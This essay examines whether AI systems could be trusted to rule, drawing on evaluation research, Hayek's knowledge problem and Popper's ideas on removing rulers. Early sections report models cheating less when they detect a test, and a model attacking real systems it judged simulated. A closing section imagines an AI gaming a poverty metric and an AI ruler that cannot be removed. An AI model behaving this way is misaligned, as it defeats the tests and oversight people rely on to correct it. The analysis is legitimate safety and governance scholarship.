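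Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. They could judge whether its arguments were clear and whether it had found mistakes in theirs, but they disagree about the conclusions, so their approval would be better evidence of skill in argument than of moral truth. In a Forethought podcast, Adelstein and the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, also discussed letting AIs design the tests to build up to better and better evaluators. Moorhouse doubted that this would work well enough. If the first evaluator has a blind spot, it may approve a successor with the same one, and people would have no independent way to notice.

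### When the judge knows it is a test

An exam for an AI ruler also has to establish how the AI would behave in office. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal states suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

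A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut this to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment.

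Even so, test awareness could make a clean record much weaker evidence. A system that cheated 34 per cent of the time would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of completing 20 independent trials without cheating, so 20 clean trials would be strong evidence against such a system. If the same system recognised the trials and cheated in only 7 per cent of them, it would have a clean record nearly one time in four. If it recognised every test and never cheated in one, no number of tests would reveal that it cheated elsewhere.

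A model may also mistake reality for a test, and an AI ruler that did so might treat a real crisis as an exercise. The UK's AI Security Institute investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's systems during an evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in replications the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation.

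Developers also use one AI to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

Test awareness undermines tests of ability less than tests of conduct. A model that recognises a forecasting contest can deliberately do badly, but it can't predict an election correctly just by wanting to. A good score therefore shows real ability, whereas a model may behave well only because it knows it is being watched. Kogelmann's suffrage exam likewise can establish what the people taking it know, but not what they would do with a vote.

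### The checks that remain

Where events show whether a judge was right, its track record is the best available check, but the record must be long if the judge is supposed to be nearly infallible. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI errs less than once in 1,000 decisions, people would need to see about 3,000 decisions in a row without a mistake. An AI could build that record within days in weather forecasting or tax assessment. No government makes 3,000 decisions about war, so confidence in the AI's judgment there would have to come from its record on other matters.

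Rival AIs can help people check answers they couldn't assess unaided. One system could look for flaws in another's proposal and explain them in terms a legislator could verify. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments might hand over power only if the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind agreed on a plan. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Disagreement is more useful, because if two models give incompatible answers, at least one of them must be wrong. Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed training AIs to follow different principles of reasoning and seeing where they converged. This would make agreement more informative if the training produced different mistakes.

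Trial periods avoid part of the testing problem by using real decisions. An AI could run a small public service for several years, alongside similar services run by human managers, before it took on anything larger. Because its decisions would have real consequences, correctly recognizing that the situation was real would give it no reason to behave differently. The trial would also reveal practical failures that nobody had thought to test for.

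But an AI on trial knows that people can still remove it, so one with bad motives would have good reason to behave well until its rule became permanent. A trial can't test how the AI would behave after that, because it is only a trial if people can still remove the AI. They can keep checking it in this way only while they keep that power.

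## Local knowledge and central planning

Even a judge who reasons better than everyone else needs facts, and often only the people on the spot know them. Economists began arguing about this a century ago. According to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the Viennese economist Otto Neurath claimed after the First World War that wartime planning had shown a government could run a complex economy, perhaps even without money. Ludwig von Mises disagreed, arguing in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that if the state owned every factory and machine, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no meaningful prices, and planners couldn't tell which way of making something was cheapest.

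The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They would announce a price for each good and see how factory managers and shoppers responded, then raise it if there was a shortage and lower it if there was a surplus. Almost thirty years later, Lange thought even this was unnecessary, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

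### Hayek's argument

Hayek's 1945 essay was largely a response to Lange and his allies. Hayek grants that if someone knew everybody's wants, all the available resources and every method of production, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But nobody has all this information. A well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge and still not know which machine is idle today, or which cargo ship is about to leave half empty. A shipper who fills that ship does something as useful as finding a better technique, and may be the only person who knows of the opportunity.

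Knowledge like this goes out of date quickly, and official statistics lose most of it. To produce a national total, statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in quality and location, even though a particular decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concludes that the people who know the circumstances should make the decisions. They know little about the rest of the economy, but most of what they need to know is how scarce each thing has become compared with others, which they can learn from prices without knowing the cause.

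Later writers add that much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't fully state it. The word doesn't appear in Hayek's essay. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, developed the idea in more detail. It strengthens the case against central planning, because people can't fully report tacit knowledge to a planner even if they want to. But some local knowledge is easy to report, such as the fact that a machine is idle. Better communications could therefore solve part of Hayek's problem, but not the tacit part.

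### A tin shortage, read in two ways

Hayek's example is a shortage of tin. Suppose tin costs $30 a kilogram and a mine closes, leaving three firms 100 tonnes short. A cannery could replace up to 60 tonnes with another material at $32 a kilogram, a solder maker up to 50 tonnes at $36, and a foundry up to 80 tonnes at $45. As the firms bid for the remaining tin, its price rises to $36. The cannery replaces 60 tonnes, the solder maker replaces 40 and the foundry replaces none, so the substitutes cost $3.36 million in total. If a planner who knew nothing about the firms cut their supplies equally, the substitutes would cost about $3.77 million.

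On one reading of Hayek, the planner's problem is getting information to the centre. All three replacement costs existed before the mine closed, but in three different offices. A planner who could collect them accurately and in time could order the same savings, and Hayek accepts that this is "just conceptually possible". Under Lange's scheme, the planner wouldn't need to collect them, because the firms would respond to an official price of $36 just as they would to a market price. The planner would still have to act quickly. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) treats reaction time as a separate part of Hayek's case, since conditions may change while the centre is gathering reports.

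On another reading, the knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts, so the planner's problem is how to generate it. Suppose the solder maker has never tried using less tin. The high price gives it a reason to experiment, and after several failures it finds a recipe that saves tin at a cost of $31 a kilogram. Before those experiments, a planner who could read every firm's records would have found only the old figure of $36.

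In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) argues that competition reveals facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. In his view, many of people's most useful skills lie in noticing opportunities, and people can use these skills only when prices show them where to look. He concedes that an economy would produce more if a central computer had all the knowledge that anyone possessed or could acquire, but objects that there is no known way to give a computer all that knowledge.

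The generation reading shows that somebody has to experiment, but not that the experimenters must be independent. A planner could order the solder maker to test ten recipes. The case for dispersing power also requires that independent people try things a planner would overlook or refuse to fund. This is plausible if one planner, human or AI, chooses all the experiments, because any blind spot would affect every choice.

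### A model of when AI favours the centre

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models what happens when AI makes local knowledge transferable. The model has two local managers and a headquarters, such as two café managers and a franchise company. Each café is a physical asset. Each manager also starts with an information asset, such as knowledge of the neighbourhood's tastes, and the café is worthless to anyone without it.

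The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning about local customers or improving the supply chain. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, under which each party receives the average amount it adds across every possible order in which the parties could join the business. A manager joins before headquarters in half of these orders, so the manager's share depends partly on what he or she could earn without headquarters. Owning the café therefore gives a manager a stronger reason to learn about the neighbourhood, because the manager could still profit from that knowledge if negotiations with headquarters failed.

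The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ is how many times more an extra unit of effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. The autonomy parameter α is the fraction of that single-café yield that a manager could obtain without headquarters. If v is the single-café yield, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is

λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés

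v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certain to produce more if this condition holds, and may do so even if it doesn't. If α is 0.2, central ownership produces more whenever coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

This comparison assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If it can't, a second café is useless to headquarters without the second manager, and the multiplier drops out of the first expression. A manager's incentive is then v/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership, so local ownership is better whenever managers can achieve anything alone. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formal version of Hayek's argument.

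AI can reverse the result by turning the managers' knowledge into something headquarters can copy. Software can learn from recordings of skilled people at work, or find patterns in sales data that no manager had noticed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that a shopkeeper may once have known best which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but that Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from its checkout data.

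AI also increases how much headquarters can handle at once. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them. Central ownership is then sure to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés, the multiplier must exceed the following values:

| Cafés headquarters can process | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.02 | 8.06 |
| 50 | 2.41 | 3.22 |
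| 100 | 1.20 | 1.61 |

### How much the model supports

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that managers can't work with each other unless headquarters takes part. This simplifies the mathematics, but it excludes prices, which Hayek thought made central control unnecessary by letting strangers coordinate without a centre. The model therefore favours headquarters, because its managers have no other way to coordinate.

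The franchise also operates in a wider market, so it can look up the price of coffee beans and the going wage. The planner of a whole economy would have to work these out, as Mises pointed out. Managers in the model are rewarded for learning, so some knowledge is created in it, but nobody can invent a product or open a rival café. The model also assumes that the parties choose the ownership arrangement that creates the most value between them, but a government that takes over cafés doesn't need to ask the managers and may want something other than the greatest output.

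The early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Across American retail, the combined share of the four largest firms rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

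These cases show that headquarters can take over many routine decisions. They are weaker evidence about planning an economy, because a chain that baked the wrong biscuits would lose customers to its competitors. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that some decisions may stay local even if AI makes every decision. A rover on Mars can't wait minutes for instructions from Earth, and historical data are of little use in very rare situations. They expect such exceptions to make up a shrinking part of the economy.

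### Knowledge can also move outwards

Goldfarb's comment published with the model, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that AI could have the opposite effect. People at headquarters who understand marketing and supply chains hold much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, while the local cafés already follow a manual for many tasks. If AI made the headquarters' skills available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. In the model, this would raise α. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in the chain of 100 cafés, central ownership needs a multiplier about a third larger.

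Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge may move away from the centre, but think the centre will still have the advantage where coordination is very important. Goldfarb replies that coordination doesn't require central ownership. Platforms such as Shopify provide payments and logistics to huge numbers of small sellers, who make their own business decisions. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

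This is a good reply to the claim that AI must centralise business. It is less reassuring about power, because a platform's owner can change the fees or exclude a seller. Shopkeepers who depend on one platform make many decisions but may not have rights that nobody can take away. Both sides cite a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that one person will run a billion-dollar company. Such a company would give one person a lot of economic power, but if thousands of people could start one, power might still be widely spread.

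### Knowledge that doesn't exist yet

Goldfarb mostly disagrees with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig about where existing knowledge will go. Others think this misses Hayek's main point. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) accepts that AI strengthens the case for some planning, especially inside firms and governments. But he argues that prediction is different from discovery, and that simulated prices can't stand in for market prices, which come from people who stand to gain or lose by their choices. Zou also doubts that people would report truthfully to a planner. In the tin example, each firm would have a reason to exaggerate how much it would lose by using less, so that the planner would cut another firm's supply.

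Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives examples of what a planner might miss. A bank manager senses from a borrower's posture and speech that something is wrong, but can't list the cues. A planner could try to train a model on recordings of these meetings, but somebody would have to decide what to record, and might leave out the handshake or the pauses that mattered. The Cosmos Institute also argues that the manager pays attention partly because a bad decision could damage her reputation.

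The bank-manager argument is weaker because people have said the same of other tacit skills that machines later acquired. Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. The Cosmos Institute concedes that self-driving cars now work very well, but replies that reading people's intentions is a different kind of task from steering through traffic. That may be so, but cameras and microphones can record many cues that nobody chose in advance, so an AI might learn which ones matter even if nobody can name them.

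The Cosmos Institute's other main example, the Walkman, doesn't depend on what machines can perceive. Sony's surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, over the rest of the company's objections. The Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted could have revealed the demand, because the product helped create it.

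The Walkman supports the generation reading, but it is a poor example of local autonomy, because Morita overruled everyone else from the top of a large company. He did not need permission from a national planner, however, and customers could have refused to buy the result. The example therefore supports having many companies that can back different ideas, even if each has a powerful boss.

A central AI might also make discoveries. AI has already solved open problems in mathematics, so it isn't limited to repeating its training data. Instead of relying on surveys, a central AI could sell trial versions of a thousand products and watch what people did. The Cosmos Institute is right that somebody must run such trials, but that alone doesn't rule out an AI with a large budget. A better reason to keep independent firms is that they can keep pursuing an idea after the central AI has rejected it.

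### What would decide between the readings

Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, suggests that the debate over central planning has revived because neither Mises nor Hayek showed conclusively that it is impossible in principle. Simulations haven't settled the matter either. In Fernández Salguero's *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a simulated planner had an average welfare loss of 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the better of two market systems. But only the planner could use the table of which industries needed which inputs, and about 41 per cent of the industries in a typical simulated economy had no firms. Innovation was modelled only as a penalty, so nobody could discover anything. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result does not establish that planning is better.

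A failed prediction doesn't always show which reading is right. Sunstein (2024), in *The AI Calculation Debate*, says that AI could not have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, and blames a lack of adequate data rather than randomness. This may have been a transmission problem, in which the data existed but nobody had collected them, or the data may not have existed yet because her success depended on how listeners later influenced each other.

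In a better test, researchers would give an AI all the available records about several hundred proposed products, ask it to predict their sales, and then launch all of them, including those it expected to fail. Accurate predictions would mean that the relevant knowledge already existed and only needed collecting. If the predictions stayed poor however much pre-launch data the AI received, but became accurate after a few weeks of trial sales, the trials would have generated the knowledge.

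Another experiment would test whether independence matters by giving a central AI and a group of independent firms the same models, data and total budget, and letting both run trials. Fernández Salguero recommends similar simulations, in which planners and firms would search a changing set of technologies, make irreversible investments and learn from failures. If the independent firms kept finding valuable products that the central AI had passed over, that would be evidence for dispersing decisions even when everyone has excellent AI.

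Hayek argued in his 1968 lecture that nobody can test how well competition works in the cases where it matters, because nobody knows which facts it failed to discover. But researchers can compare what two methods find without knowing everything there was to find. Hayek made such a comparison in the same lecture when he said that societies that use competition have discovered more than others.

The evidence so far suggests that both readings are partly right. Computers took over decisions about baking and restocking once headquarters could collect the data, which fits the transmission reading. The generation reading is strongest for new products, where the past is a poor guide. If so, AI will weaken Hayek's argument first for routine decisions and may never remove it for new ventures, although it may change who has to carry them out.

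### From markets to politics

Hayek thought the problem of scattered knowledge arose in nearly all social life, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies it to lawmakers who want to regulate AI before they understand it. But politics has no equivalent of market prices. A firm that buys tin learns within days that the price has risen, and by how much. An election happens every few years and combines thousands of issues in one choice, so the winners learn little from it about any one issue. Hayek's argument therefore gives little direct support to voting.

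Local knowledge can be a reason for local control. A town may know that its clinic closes just before the last bus arrives, and could change the opening hours without waiting for a ministry, though it could also report the problem to the ministry. The case for letting the town decide is stronger when the facts change faster than the ministry can respond, or when nobody knows what will work until some towns have tried it. Even then, one town's experiment may harm its neighbours, for instance if it lets a factory pollute a shared river.

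An autocrat could accept all this and leave markets and towns alone, but permission that can be revoked might not be enough. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers work harder to learn about their neighbourhoods because they would still have their cafés if negotiations failed. This incentive would weaken or disappear if a ruler could confiscate a café whenever it became valuable. That is an instrumental reason for rights that a ruler can't take away, but it applies mainly to property and local powers, and it matters less if an AI can acquire the knowledge without the managers' effort.

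Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that economic centralisation can concentrate political power. Large firms can spend more on lobbying, and companies whose AI systems search and summarise the news can influence what the public hears. If AI makes people's skills less valuable, they may also invest less in education, which could weaken democracy in the long run.

In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the idea of AI-run socialism a superficial critique of Hayek, partly because Hayek was concerned with creating information as well as processing it. Acemoglu sees a deeper challenge in the possibility that markets may no longer keep information dispersed if a few companies build the models that everybody uses. He still wants decentralisation but thinks it may now require regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed.

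Acemoglu also distinguishes what a ruler knows from what a ruler wants. He argues that Stalin had enough information about how much grain Ukraine needed and used it to take as much as possible, so a better planning computer would not have prevented the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s.

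## Popper on removing rulers and reversing policies

Soviet citizens who understood what Stalin was doing had no peaceful way to remove him. Karl Popper thought political philosophy should begin with that problem. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he asked in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* how we can organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. Thinkers from Plato to Marx had instead asked who should rule, and had answered with the wise, the people or the workers.

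Popper asked how bad rulers can be removed, rather than who should rule. This makes democracy easier to defend, because the defence doesn't depend on the people being the best judges. It requires only that some rulers turn out badly and that people who have lived under a government are in some position to judge it. Popper took democracy to mean the rule of law under which a majority vote can dismiss the government. In his 1988 essay, he gave ancient Athens as an early example. The Athenians knew that a popular vote could create a tyrant, so they allowed citizens to vote to banish a powerful leader as a precaution, without a trial.

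Henri Bergson introduced the term "open society" in 1932. According to Royer and Matei (2023), in *Open Society Unresolved*, Popper used it for a society whose members can criticise its taboos and make their own decisions. Political solutions in such a society are always provisional, because anyone may be wrong, including the people in charge. Popper called the most fundamental problem of politics "the control of the controller" (quoted in Cornelissen, 2014, *Politics between philosophy and polemics*). A council of experts or a superhuman AI would pose the same problem if it could make serious mistakes.

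Voters can't dismiss the right people unless they know whom to blame. Popper therefore opposed proportional representation, which usually leads to coalitions. Each party in a coalition can blame its partners, and a party that loses votes may stay in office by finding a new partner. He preferred two large parties, one of which governs alone until the voters throw it out. A party that has lost two or three elections in a row has a strong reason to rethink its ideas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that one party seldom controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress in the United States, one of his two model countries, so blame is hard to assign there too.

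Popper's argument doesn't support dispersing every kind of power. He wanted to spread the power to dismiss a government very widely, but he also wanted the government to have enough power to be responsible for the results.

### One institution at a time

Popper applied similar reasoning to policy in a 1940 lecture, which the blogger leontrolski reposted in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022). Popper described a "Utopian engineer" as someone who draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to match it. A "piecemeal engineer" instead looks for the worst existing evils, changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, and adjusts it based on the results.

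Small changes are easier to learn from. If a government changes only its unemployment insurance and long-term unemployment then rises, it knows to examine that change first. If it introduces ten reforms at once, any one of the ten, or any of the 45 pairs among them, might be responsible.

Popper also argued that the power needed to make large changes makes their failures harder to detect. Rebuilding a society makes life harder for many people for a long time, so the planners have to ignore many complaints. When they suppress the unreasonable ones, they will suppress reasonable ones too. Even a benevolent dictator will then struggle to find out whether a policy is working. Powerful interests also come to depend on the project's success, and people who have made sacrifices for it become attached to the plan.

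Popper argued that we can learn from small social experiments, such as a new tax or a new kind of insurance, because they take place under realistic conditions within an ordinary society. He accepted that, as a Utopian might object, we can't learn how socialism would work in a whole country by trying it in one isolated village. He added that engineers can design a whole factory from a blueprint only because they have already corrected many mistakes in earlier machines.

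Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, objects that Popper left out a third option, tackling a group of connected problems together. A reformer who accepts only immediate improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a larger one would. Some changes also have to be made all at once, such as a country's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Alexander's examples of successful large reforms are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the social programme of Clement Attlee's postwar government in Britain.

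This is a good objection to a strict rule of changing one thing at a time, but both governments faced elections. The Conservatives who replaced Attlee in 1951 returned most of the steel industry to private owners and kept the National Health Service. A large reform can therefore be compatible with error correction if a later government can keep some parts and undo others. Popper's reasons for caution still apply, since large reforms are usually harder to evaluate and undo.

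The line between piecemeal and Utopian reform is also hard to draw. Cornelissen argues that it can't rest on scientific reasoning about means alone, because people also need a way to reason about ends. Popper had trouble applying the distinction himself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote the book. A better test would have been whether anyone could stop or reverse a reform.

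### From noticing a mistake to reversing it

Error correction has five stages, and different institutions serve each one.

| Stage | Who does it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Statisticians, auditors, researchers, people affected by the policy | Officials measure the wrong thing |
| Report | Journalists, complaints offices, whistleblowers | People who fear punishment keep quiet |
| Contest | Opposition parties, unions, civic groups | Critics are too scattered to put pressure on anyone |
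| Remove | Voters, legislatures with a power of impeachment or no confidence | Rulers cancel the vote, or voters blame the wrong people |
| Reverse | Legislatures, courts, the civil service | People who profit from the policy block its repeal |

A correction can stall at any stage. Soviet planners judged furniture makers partly by how much raw material they used, so the makers could score better by making bigger sofas and heavier chandeliers. Alexander recounts that in 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that chandeliers might pull out of the ceiling. He had noticed the mistake, but nobody outside the planning system could contest his remedy, which was to have central planners set prices.

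Correction doesn't always require all five stages. A minister may repeal a bad rule to avoid losing an election, but only if the threat of removal is credible and someone keeps reminding the minister of it.

Contesting a decision therefore takes more than discussion. Members of a citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, can study a problem carefully and recommend a solution, but the assembly then disbands. If the government ignores their recommendation, they have no organisation to keep pressing for it. The American philosopher John Dewey used the word "public" for people who recognise that a problem affects them and act together to deal with it. Unlike an assembly, such a public can last for years.

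David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes one public of this kind, which formed around an American algorithm for deciding which patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness, joined in. The participants took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. They kept going partly because they had personal interests at stake.

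ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota, shows how an organised public can survive a serious disagreement. Its members include churches, Muslim organisations, rural groups and about 500 childcare centres. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the ruling angered the coalition's progressive Christians, but its Muslim groups and some rural members supported it. The leaders had been meeting regularly for years to negotiate their differences, and they decided to stay together. In 2023 they helped pass a large package of social legislation, although its supporters had only a one-vote majority in the state senate. A temporary panel might have designed the same package, but it couldn't have spent the following year gathering votes for it.

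These are selected successes. Organisation lets people contest a decision, but doesn't ensure that they are right. An organised public can also defend a mistake or attack democracy itself, and civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis to power.

### Fewer mistakes or shorter ones

A simple formula shows how good a ruler would have to be to make up for being hard to correct. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and Popper proposed nothing of the kind:

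expected harm = serious errors per year × yearly harm from each error × years until correction

Suppose that every serious error does one unit of harm per year until someone corrects it.

| Type of government | Errors per year | Years until correction | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters can remove it | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Better ruler, hard to correct | 0.01 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Far better ruler, very hard to correct | 0.001 | 100 | 0.10 |

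The first government makes a serious mistake every 20 years on average, the second every 100 years and the third every 1,000 years. The last column also gives the average number of uncorrected errors at any time. The second ruler makes a fifth as many mistakes as the first government, but each one lasts seven and a half times as long, so it does more harm in total. The third ruler does half as much harm as the first government, even though its mistakes last 25 times as long.

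A much better ruler can therefore do less total harm than the removable government, as long as its errors eventually end. If they never ended, then after 200 years its uncorrected mistakes would be doing as much harm each year as the removable government's, and they would keep accumulating. After about 400 years, its total harm would be greater too. This would give someone who cared about the distant future a strong reason not to choose the better ruler, though someone who cared only about the next few decades still might.

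The comparison also assumes people know how often each ruler makes mistakes. No track record could be long enough to confirm that a ruler makes only one serious error per 1,000 years. If there were even a one in ten chance that the third ruler's true rate was 0.01, its expected harm would rise to 0.19, almost as high as the removable government's. People can more easily judge how long correction takes, because they can see whether elections happen and whether defeated governments leave.

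### Do voters punish the right people?

Elections correct mistakes less well if voters punish a government for things it can't control. In the best-known claim of this kind, the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916 cost President Woodrow Wilson votes in the beach communities that November.

The evidence for this claim is weak. Fowler and Hall compared every recorded fatal shark attack in American history with county results in presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic effect. The New Jersey result also shrank when they corrected errors in the data and tried other statistical models. According to a blog post on the dispute, *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019), Achen and Bartels replied that Fowler and Hall's estimates were similar to theirs. But they agreed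 that a typical shark attack would not affect a presidential election, and expected an effect only when people suffered substantial economic losses and explicitly blamed the president.

There is more evidence about other events, but it is mixed. A later team repeated three prominent studies, one on droughts and floods, one on tornadoes, and one on college football results, and found that each held up well in some respects and poorly in others.

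In *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2017), Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg show that rational voters may change their votes after an event that no politician caused, because the event can teach them about the people in office. A flood, for example, may reveal that the mayor neglected the drains. In *Make It Rain?*, Gasper and Reeves studied American elections for president and governor between 1970 and 2006. They found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage, but reacted far more strongly to how officials responded.

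Elections are useful even when voters often misjudge governments. Suppose voters remove a bad government 60 per cent of the time and a good one 40 per cent of the time. With elections every four years, a bad government lasts 6.7 years on average and a good one lasts ten. If voters tossed coins instead, each kind would last eight years on average, and only one bad government in 32 would survive five elections. But random voting would give governments no electoral reason to perform well, and the replacement might be no better.

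The quality of elections affects the comparison with other rulers. If mistakes last 6.7 years instead of four, the removable government's expected harm rises from 0.20 to 0.33, slightly more than the second ruler's. Popper's argument is therefore much stronger if voters can usually recognise a disastrous government.

### Abolishing elections and blocking reforms

Voters can elect someone who abolishes elections. This creates a paradox for anyone who thinks the people have a right to rule, because respecting their decision means ending their rule. Popper avoided the paradox by denying that a majority, however large, is entitled to give up the power to dismiss governments. His principle permits almost any policy, but not one that makes later correction impossible.

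That settles what a majority may do, but a majority can still do otherwise. Constitutions that require two-thirds or three-quarters of the vote for such a change make it less likely. These requirements work only if judges, soldiers and officials refuse to obey a leader who ignores the constitution. Parties also have to accept defeat, which they are more willing to do when they expect a fair chance of winning later.

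Safeguards against bad changes can also block good ones. The ten years of argument over kidneys may have produced a fairer rule, but patients had to live with the old one in the meantime. If an additional veto reduced the removable government's serious errors from 0.05 to 0.03 per year but doubled the time needed to correct them from four years to eight, expected harm would rise from 0.20 to 0.24. A veto is most useful where mistakes are hard to reverse, and it does the most damage where the main problem is an old mistake that needs fixing. Popper's argument is therefore a better defence of removable governments than of systems with many vetoes.

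### Mistakes with no second try

Learning from mistakes is impossible if the first mistake is fatal. Suppose that one serious error in 100 leads to an irreversible catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. A government that makes 0.05 serious errors per year then has about a 5 per cent chance of causing one within a century. The ruler who makes 0.001 per year has about a 0.1 per cent chance. Faster correction does not reduce either risk, so the more accurate ruler has a large advantage.

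Dispersed power can help only by making a fatal mistake less likely. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before a war, for example, protects against rash action but not against failure to act. During a fast-moving epidemic, requiring everyone to agree could itself be the fatal mistake.

Lock-in, a state in which a set of values or rulers can no longer be changed, is a different kind of irreversible mistake. A ruler who achieves it may do nothing terrible at first, but nobody else can correct the ruler's later mistakes, including mistakes about circumstances that didn't exist when the lock-in began. A country that accepts lock-in because its ruler is good now is relying on that ruler to remain good indefinitely.

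### Faster errors and immovable rulers

AI could make governments both more accurate and harder to correct. A government that used it to make ten times as many decisions, with the same error rate per decision, would make ten times as many serious errors. To keep the expected harm at 0.20, it would have to correct each error within about five months, so it could not wait for the next election.

Rapid change can also make effects hard to trace, even if every change is small. If school reforms take two years to show results and a government introduces one every month, 24 reforms will be under way before anyone can judge the first. AI could help with this problem and make Popper's piecemeal method more practical, for example by planning which districts should adopt a reform first so that officials could compare them with the rest.

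AI may make it harder to remove a ruler. Alexander points out that few societies have an army large enough to force a policy on everyone if all the citizens resist. Rulers depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state, and workers to produce and pay taxes. If AI systems did most of this work and obeyed only the ruler, strikes and mutinies would be much less effective, and a ruler who lost an election could stay in office. The law might still give everyone a vote, but power would no longer be dispersed, because one person could take that vote away.

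Parties accept defeat partly because they hope to return to power. If both sides believed that the next winner would control an obedient AI police force and never leave office, each would have a reason to reject defeat. That belief alone could damage democracy before any such force existed.

An AI ruler would also remove a limit that Popper took for granted, the human lifespan. In the 1940 lecture, he argued that Utopian projects take longer than one lifetime and that successors are likely to change the plan. He considered this a reason to expect such projects to fail, but a ruler's death is also a chance to abandon a bad project. An AI could follow the same blueprint for centuries without that chance arising.

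AI could strengthen or weaken organised publics. Campaigns can use it to send each group of voters a different message, which is cheaper than building a coalition and may win more votes in the short run. But voters who have never met or bargained with each other may split at the first disagreement. A coalition like ISAIAH might instead use AI to find proposals that all its members could accept. There is little research on which use will matter more.

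### Could an AI correct itself?

An AI ruler might need little outside correction if it were good at finding its own mistakes. It could monitor the effects of every policy, test alternatives and reverse its decisions without embarrassment. Popper hoped that politicians would one day look for their own mistakes instead of explaining them away, and an AI might do this better than any politician. It might notice within a week that a new benefit form was confusing applicants, and replace it the same day.

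This would work best for mistakes about means, where the AI can compare the result with its goal. It wouldn't work if the goal were wrong. An AI that had learned to reduce recorded poverty might make it harder for poor people to register, then count the fall in the figure as a success. More monitoring of the same figure wouldn't help, and neither would a second AI with the same goal. People who were turned away would know that something was wrong, but the AI might treat their complaints as obstacles to a successful policy.

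An AI could try to avoid this by treating its goals as uncertain and inviting people to challenge them. That would make it better than a dictator who punishes critics. But the AI would still decide which challenges to accept, and if it judged them badly, people would need the power to change it without its consent.

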